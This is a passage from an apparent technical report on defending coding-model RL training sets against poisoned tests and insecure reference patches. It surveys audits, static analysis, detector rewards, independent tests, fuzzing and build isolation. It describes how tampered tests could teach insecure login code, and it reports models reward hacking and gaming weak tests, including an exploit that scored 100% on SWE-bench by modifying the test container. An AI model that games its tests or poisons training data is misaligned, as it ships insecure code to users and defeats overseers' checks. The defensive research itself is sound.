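The first step is to suspend the contributor's tasks without deleting them. Early accusations can be wrong, as Collin's suspension showed, and the builder will need the tasks as evidence. In Xue's system, withdrawal is a reversible mark on the author's record, which suits this stage.

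Next, the builder searches for the person in every role. For example, if the contributor wrote 11 of the tasks and approved another four, the builder removes those 15 from the set. If 138 further tasks use one of the contributor's tests as a pass-to-pass test, it may be enough to take the contributor's tests off the list that decides the reward, and then check that the remaining tests still work. If the person had been a maintainer with wide powers, the search would be much larger. Collin's review of xz covered almost three years of commits, and he reverted some harmless ones to make the code easier to maintain.

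The builder should next search for copies in other datasets. Jahanshahi and Mockus's method finds identical files by their Git hashes, even in unrelated projects, but changing a single character gives a file a different hash. A second search for similar text can find edited copies. In Xue's experiments, exact hashes recovered 85% to 87% of the original records after deliberate edits and deletions, and adding a similarity search raised the total to between 96% and 98%. The builder should also search by pull request number and tell the maintainers of any public dataset that contains the tasks. The maintainers can publish a corrected version, but they cannot recall copies that other developers have already downloaded.

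The training logs then show which models were trained on the tasks. Suppose the model in use was trained on nine of the 15. On five of these, every attempt received the same reward, so under GRPO the model learned nothing from them. On the other four, some attempts passed and others failed. An engineer can read those attempts to see whether the insecure ones passed more often. For the 138 tasks with borrowed tests, the engineer needs to know whether one of the contributor's tests was ever the only one that an attempt failed. A log of total rewards would not show this, so the builder should keep the result of each test. If the developer also trained a model to imitate successful attempts, that model needs a separate check.

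For the model still in training, the simplest remedy is to go back to a version saved before the model reached the first affected task. Debian did something similar with xz, returning to an older version and rebuilding its packages. Little training is lost if the first affected task came late, but if it came on the first day, the builder would have to start again.

It is harder to decide what to do with the model already in use. The builder can give ordinary requests in which the suspected flaw might appear to both this model and the version from before training, then compare their code. If the flaw is not measurably more common in the current model's code, it is reasonable to keep the model and record the result, although the comparison could miss a small effect. If the flaw is more common, the builder can retrain from an earlier version, train the model further on tasks that penalise the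 flaw, or withdraw the model until one of these is done.

Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular data from a finished model, is not yet a dependable alternative. Xue trained a small model on questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, then tried to make it forget the records of three contributors, one at a time. Before unlearning, the model could reconstruct 76% of the answers from partial prompts. After the more effective of two methods, it could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the answers in the targeted records, and it was worse at predicting the text it was supposed to keep. These methods target text that a model has learned to reproduce, so they might work even less well against a tampered test, which changes a coding habit and may leave no text to forget.

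Before any real exposure, the builder should decide how large an increase would justify withdrawing a model and who has the authority to order it. Otherwise the people who want to keep the model in service will set the threshold after seeing the result.

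## Checking tests when the reference patch is also suspect

If Jia Tan had tampered with the tests that Lasse Collin merged in June 2022, most provenance filters would still have admitted them. To catch such tests, a builder has to examine what the tests do. Researchers have published many methods for finding bad tests, but nearly all target accidental flaws, and most assume the reference patch is correct. That assumption is reasonable when an honest programmer wrote the patch, but a contributor who tampers with a test usually writes the reference patch too, which is also why the pipeline's fail-to-pass check does not stop him.

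### Rajan's audit of training data

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined patches that developers had already used to train a model. The patches came from SWE-smith, a public project that creates tasks by inserting bugs into working code. Its developers had fine-tuned SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's attempts), each kept because its patch passed the task's tests. The tests therefore determined what the model learned to imitate. The reference patch in these tasks undoes the inserted bug.

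Rajan took one trajectory per task from 12 repositories, leaving out patches identical to the reference. For each task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a probe, a short program that calls the changed code with 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the issue describes. Rajan ran the probe twice on the reference patch, dropped any input whose results differed between the two runs, and then ran the probe on the agent's patch. This gave a clear result for 873 patches, all of which had passed their tests.

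| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Wrong fix, according to the first model reviewer | 60 | 6.9% |
| Wrong fix, according to both of two model reviewers | 56 | 6.4% |
| Wrong fix, according to at least one of them | 92 | 10.5% |

Many of the 169 differences were harmless, such as a different order or format, and the first reviewer could not decide about 18 of them. All the reviewers were Claude models, and no person labelled any cases. The 12 repositories were not a random sample, so 6.9% is a rough figure for this collection and may not apply to others. On a second training set, R2E-Gym, the same method gave a rate of 5.4% across 485 patches.

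One of the wrong fixes was to an OAuth token endpoint, the part of a login system that issues access tokens. The agent's patch dropped the checks for an HTTPS connection and for the signature method, but it still passed the tests. In R2E-Gym, a wrong fix sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website despite a setting meant to prevent that. The training data therefore contained insecure code that had passed its tests, which is what an attacker would want, although nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with these tests.

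Rajan also looked for weak tests directly, by asking a model to write patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such a patch for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8% on average. A low rate may therefore only mean that the attacking model was weak. Comparing the passing patches with the reference patch was essential, because when Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

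Repairing the tests was harder than finding the weak ones. A model wrote new tests to block the false solutions, and Rajan ran each on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan rechecked six failing tests from a related run and found an ordinary mistake in each, such as a wrong import path. A model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. It classified 92 tests as blocking their target, but of the 61 classifications that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong.

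Later versions of the repair process did better. Rajan eventually confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data and, for 290 of them, obtained a test that passes on the reference patch and fails on the wrong fix.

### When the reference has the same flaw

That last condition works against a builder when the reference patch is insecure. In the invented login example, suppose that the contributor's own patch ignores the time limit on tokens. The audit would then clear insecure solutions and flag secure ones:

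| Item checked | Honest reference | Reference that ignores expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt that ignores expiry | Differs, so flagged | Matches, so cleared |
| Attempt that checks expiry | Matches, so cleared | Differs, so flagged |
| New test that expects an expired token to fail | Passes on the reference, so kept | Fails on the reference, so discarded |

The builder would discard the one test that could have exposed the attack. If about six in ten new tests fail on the reference because of ordinary mistakes, the builder would probably not notice that this failure was different.

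Rajan's method is therefore good at finding weak tests in honest pull requests. It could also catch a tampered test that one person added to a project if the test was later used to evaluate someone else's sound fix. It cannot catch a pull request whose patch and tests share a flaw. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses a model to read the code and decide whether an agent's patch is equivalent to the reference. This avoids having to run tests, but a correct answer is still misleading if the reference is insecure.

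A builder can get more from these methods by treating the reference patch as one more candidate. Rajan found 15 harmless cases in which the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did, so a disagreement sometimes points to a problem with the reference. For the same reason, it is worth keeping tests that were discarded for failing on the reference. If such a test passes on most of ten independent attempts, it probably works, unlike a test with a wrong import path, which will fail on every solution. An engineer should then find out why the reference fails it.

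These attempts should include some that failed the original tests. If a tampered test rejects secure code, every secure attempt will fail it, and a comparison limited to passing attempts will exclude them. None of these studies tried this approach on a malicious reference, and it would fail if most models made the same mistake as the contributor.

### Static analysis

A static analyser searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it. It needs no reference patch, so it can examine the reference itself. Its rules mostly describe accidental mistakes, but a rule matches a flaw whether or not the author intended it.

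Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, tested two analysers, Semgrep and Bandit, on deliberately induced flaws. To the issue descriptions of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks, they added requests meant to lead a repair agent to write insecure code while fixing the bug. They altered each task once for each of five kinds of flaw, which gave 750 issues. Depending on the model, 48.5% to 54.0% of the resulting patches contained the intended flaw and passed the full test suite. Of those patches, Semgrep flagged 31.6% to 39.6%, and Bandit, which examines only Python, flagged 10.4% to 13.2%. The two tools' average accuracy on all the patches was 39.4%.

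Semgrep did best on flaws that involve a recognisable function, such as one that runs a system command or loads data unsafely. It did worse when the danger depended on context, for example when an outsider could choose where a program writes a file. The switched-off certificate checks in Roesner and Kohno's experiment should be fairly easy for a rule to find, because the code must contain an instruction that disables them. A login system that never checks whether a token has expired contains no such instruction, so an analyser would need a rule about what login code must include.

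### Vulnerability detectors as a second reward

Developers can add a second reward alongside the tests by using the verdict of a vulnerability detector, a model trained on labelled examples of secure and insecure code. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* describes static analysers as less suitable for this because they are slow, cover a limited range of flaws and often need code that compiles.

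The detector in that paper has 8 billion parameters. When it was told which type of flaw to look for, 59% of the code it flagged across four sets of test examples was really vulnerable (its precision), and it flagged 81% of the vulnerable code (its recall). Without that hint, precision fell to 54% and recall to 79%. The builder of a training set usually does not know which flaw an attacker has chosen. Peng and colleagues found vulnerabilities in only about one in twenty ordinary fixes, so a larger share of the detector's flags would probably be wrong on such fixes. The detector's developers were concerned with models' ordinary mistakes rather than malice.

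A second reward helps most when a test merely omits a security check. Suppose all eight attempts at the login fix pass the tests, but two of them ignore expiry. If a perfect detector adds one point for secure code, the six secure attempts earn 2 points each and the two insecure ones earn 1. Under GRPO, each secure attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each insecure one has −1.73, so the model learns to check expiry.

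If the test rejects secure code, however, the insecure attempts earn a point from the test and the secure ones earn a point from the detector. All eight rewards equal 1, so the model learns nothing from the task. The detector cancels the tampered test's effect only because it is perfect and has the same weight as the test.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, gave the two parts unequal weights:

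R = 0.6 × (test score) + 0.4 × (security score)

With these weights and a pass-or-fail test, an insecure attempt that passed would earn 0.6 and a secure one that failed would earn 0.4. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be +1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the detector. For the detector to outweigh a tampered test, it needs a larger weight than the test, which also increases the effect of its false alarms.

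Sijwali and Saha used a different training algorithm, with a security score from Bandit to discourage the model from taking insecure shortcuts. In their pilot of 20 prompts, Bandit found no problems in any of the evaluated code, so the score did not distinguish between the models.

### Tests written from the problem statement

A builder can also ask someone who has not seen the reference patch or the contributor's tests to write new tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) automates this with an AI agent that receives the problem statement and the original code, and writes a program to judge solutions. The agent is not given the reference patch, the official tests or any attempted solutions. Zhang and colleagues designed the system to supply checks for tasks that have none, and did not consider malicious contributors.

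They measured how well its verdicts matched those of the official tests, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Veritas scored 0.72 on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This score counts every missing verdict as an error. The solutions it judged were fairly simple: the reference patch, an empty patch, and the reference patch with one line removed. Real attempts by agents may be harder to judge.

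When the generated tests made mistakes, they mostly rejected correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Official tests tended to accept incorrect solutions, so the two kinds of test partly offset each other's errors. But a builder cannot treat every reference that fails a generated test as suspicious, because at the Terminal-Bench rate more than half of the legitimate ones would fail.

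Independent tests can also miss what the attacker left out. Zhang and colleagues tell the agent to check the outcomes the task requires and to make each check as loose as possible. If an issue about login tokens does not mention expiry, the agent has little reason to test whether the tokens expire.

A written list of security rules might help. For customer-service tasks, Veritas has a library of rules that the task descriptions leave out, such as confirming a request before making a refund. Removing the library lowered the score on those tasks from 0.79 to 0.47. Veritas does not use the library for SWE-bench, and nobody has shown that a similar list of security rules would work as well. The builder should also give the test writer the original issue, since an issue statement revised to match the contributor's tests is no longer independent of them.

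Discarding a project's tests does not always remove a malicious contributor's influence. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 5,545 tasks from existing programs without using their issues, pull requests or tests. An agent removes a working feature, describes what the feature did and writes tests for it, running the original code to get the expected results. If that code accepts expired tokens, the description and the tests may both present this as correct behaviour. The dataset builder then has to trust whoever wrote the feature instead of whoever wrote the project's tests.

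CodeMidas includes a useful later check in which an agent attempts each task four times and a reviewer compares the solutions and test results with the description. Ye and colleagues reject tasks whose tests pass wrong solutions or fail correct ones. But the check is meant to catch accidental defects, and the reviewer also sees the original code, which could mislead it if that code contains the flaw.

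### Review by a model

A model can read a patch and judge whether its author meant harm, which is closer to what the builder wants to know. Trad and colleagues gave four models the patches from their experiment along with the static analysers' findings, and the models' average accuracy was 55.4%. They were better than the analysers at recognising flaws that depended on context, but worse on some of the obvious ones. When the models could also read the altered issue, their average accuracy rose to 65.9%, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 75.8%. The most common explanation for a miss, recorded 359 times, was that the model mistook the harmful code for part of an ordinary bug fix or feature.

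This is one of the few experiments on deliberate attacks, but repair agents given misleading instructions wrote the patches, not human contributors. The harmful code was an addition that a reader could find, usually a helper function controlled by a value from outside the program. A contributor could instead leave out an expiry check, which would add nothing suspicious. The altered issues also contained the request for the insecure code, which probably helped the judges that read them, and a careful contributor's issue might not include such a clue. The accuracy figures also depend on the share of patches that were malicious, which would be much smaller in a training set.

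*Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads an agent's patch without seeing the issue and reconstructs the problem the patch was meant to solve. The system then compares that reconstructed problem with the real issue, and the agent revises the patch if they do not match. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5-mini solved from 56.2% to 63.2%. The system was meant to correct an agent's unintentional errors, but a builder could run the same comparison on a contributor's reference patch. It might flag a patch that also loosens a login check when the issue is only about an error message. The model would have less information than in the original system, which also reads the agent's record of its work, and a vague issue would match almost any reconstructed problem.

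*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) points out that checks based only on reading take few resources but can respond to a patch's style instead of what it does. Running the code gives stronger evidence but requires a working container for every task. A model's review is therefore more useful for choosing which tasks to examine further than for approving them.

### Fuzzing tests before training

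*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing, the method behind OSS-Fuzz, to the programs that compute rewards. The method runs each generated answer through the checker intended for training and a stricter one, and records every answer that only the training checker accepts.

In experiments with simple coding tasks, a deliberately faulty checker accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs, and a strict one accepted none. In a separate trial, the faulty checker initially accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs, partly because it gave credit for printing the expected text. Requiring the function to return the right value cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to zero.

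Ray's method is designed for accidental errors and requires a stricter checker that the builder trusts. In a repository task, the builder would have to create one, perhaps by adding tests for common security rules. Generating more inputs does not help if neither checker requires expired tokens to be rejected. Ray also warns that a strict checker can reject valid answers, so a builder should count those errors too.

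### A detector of superficial scripts

SWE-Universe uses a language model to detect scripts that only search the source files. Chen and colleagues run this detector while the agent that writes the scripts is still working, and a rejected script counts as a failure, so the agent has to try again.

Superficial scripts are common enough to justify using the detector. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced scripts that distinguished the broken code from the fixed code in 85.0% of cases, but this fell to 77.8% after the detector removed superficial scripts. The detector looks only for the agent's own shortcuts, so a tampered test that runs the login code and checks the result would pass.

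Chen and colleagues also built a separate agent to judge the quality of finished tasks, including whether the tests fit the description. It was 78.7% accurate against human labels. The agent looks for vague descriptions and mismatched tests, so it might catch a test that openly requires strange behavior, but a polished malicious task could score well.

### Repairing tests during training

Because some defects show up only as the model improves, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repair tasks while training continues. Their detectors flag signs of a defect, such as an attempt that edits the test files or reads stored answers. When a detector fires, a repair agent proposes a change. The system adopts it only if the task description and existing tests remain intact, the attempt that exploited the fault now fails, and known good solutions, including the reference patch, still pass.

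In experiments with a small model on Python tasks, this reduced the average rate of reward hacking during training from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new tasks that the model genuinely solved in at least one of eight tries rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. Timing mattered, since repairing each task separately before training fixed only 9 of 256 tasks and left the hacking rate at 37.2%. Copying each early repair to similar tasks fixed 192.

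One of the detectors does not use the reference patch. It generates five new inputs from the task description, runs the attempts that passed the tests on them, and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one attempt is probably wrong, and the repair agent writes a test for that case. On 32 tasks with very few tests, this reduced hacking from 22.3% to 2.1%. It could expose a missing expiry check if one of the new inputs happened to be an expired token and some attempts rejected it.

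Lu and colleagues designed all of this to stop models from taking shortcuts, but two of their conditions would protect a malicious contributor's work. The repair agent must leave existing tests intact, so it cannot remove a tampered one. It also cannot add a test that an insecure reference patch would fail, because the reference patch must still pass.

A version of the system without reference patches performed almost as well. Once an attempt passes the tests without triggering a detector, this version uses it as the known good solution. But if the original test rejects secure code, every attempt that passes will be insecure. A builder could adapt the system to send a task to a person whenever a proposed security test fails only on the reference patch.

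### Keeping the build and test phases apart

*Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) proposes phase isolation as a defence against malicious build code, such as the script that activated the xz backdoor. Building software usually involves configuring it for the machine, compiling it and then testing it. Phase isolation limits each phase to the files and commands it needs. The compiler, for example, has no ordinary reason to open the test data.

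Their prototype, Foreman, is a 177-line Python program that records which files each phase opens and compares them with a list of permissions. When they built the compromised version of xz with a rule that forbade the compile phase from opening files in the test-data directory, Foreman warned about exactly the two files that held the backdoor.

Foreman only gives warnings. A sandbox that enforced the same rule would have stopped the build from reading the files and kept the backdoor out of the library. Pappas and Gazzillo plan to develop such a sandbox. The rules must be written carefully, because xz's configuration phase opens test files for legitimate reasons, and restricting that phase as well would have produced dozens of false alarms.

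On a training machine, phase isolation would limit what planted files could do during a container build. Like isolated containers, it does not protect the reward, because a tampered test can distort the reward using only actions that the test phase permits.

Isolation can protect the reward from the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks. It worked because the tests ran in a container that the agent's patch could modify, and the scoring program relied on their output. Running the tests in a clean container prevents this, but that container will still include whatever the contributor wrote.

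### An order of checks by cost

After applying the provenance filters, a builder can start with checks that cost almost nothing per task and save the expensive ones for code where a security flaw would matter. The costs in this table are rough estimates except where the text below gives a source.

| Order | Check | Cost | Where to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolated containers, with separate build and test phases | Engineering time, mostly once | Every task, before running any of its code |
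| 2 | Static analysis of the reference patch and tests | Seconds of computing per task | Every task |
| 3 | Model review of the issue, patch, tests and analyser findings together | A few cents per task | Every task |
| 4 | Probes comparing the reference with passing and failing attempts | About five cents per task, plus computing | Every task if affordable, otherwise code that affects security |
| 5 | New tests from the original issue and a list of security rules | One agent session per task | Logins, encryption, file access and similar code |
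| 6 | A vulnerability detector or test repair during training | Extra computing throughout training | Types of flaw that the builder can name |
| 7 | Reading by a security engineer | About $50 per task | Tasks on which the other checks disagree |

The estimate for probes comes from Rajan, who spent $45.88 on model calls to probe 876 patches. At that rate, probing one patch for each of SWE-rebench V2's 32,079 tasks would cost about $1,700. Comparing several attempts would take somewhat more computing, though the same probe can be used on every attempt at a task. The estimate for an engineer is again half an hour at $100 an hour.

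The builder should keep the result of every check and not let a later passing result cancel an earlier warning. A clean Semgrep result, for example, does little to rule out a missing expiry check.

An engineer's time is best spent on tasks where the reference patch differs from most independent solutions in a way that affects security. The engineer should read the original issue and decide what a secure solution would do before opening the contributor's patch. Otherwise the patch may lead the engineer to think the project wanted the insecure behaviour. If the engineer finds that the patch is insecure, the builder should begin recalling the contributor's work.
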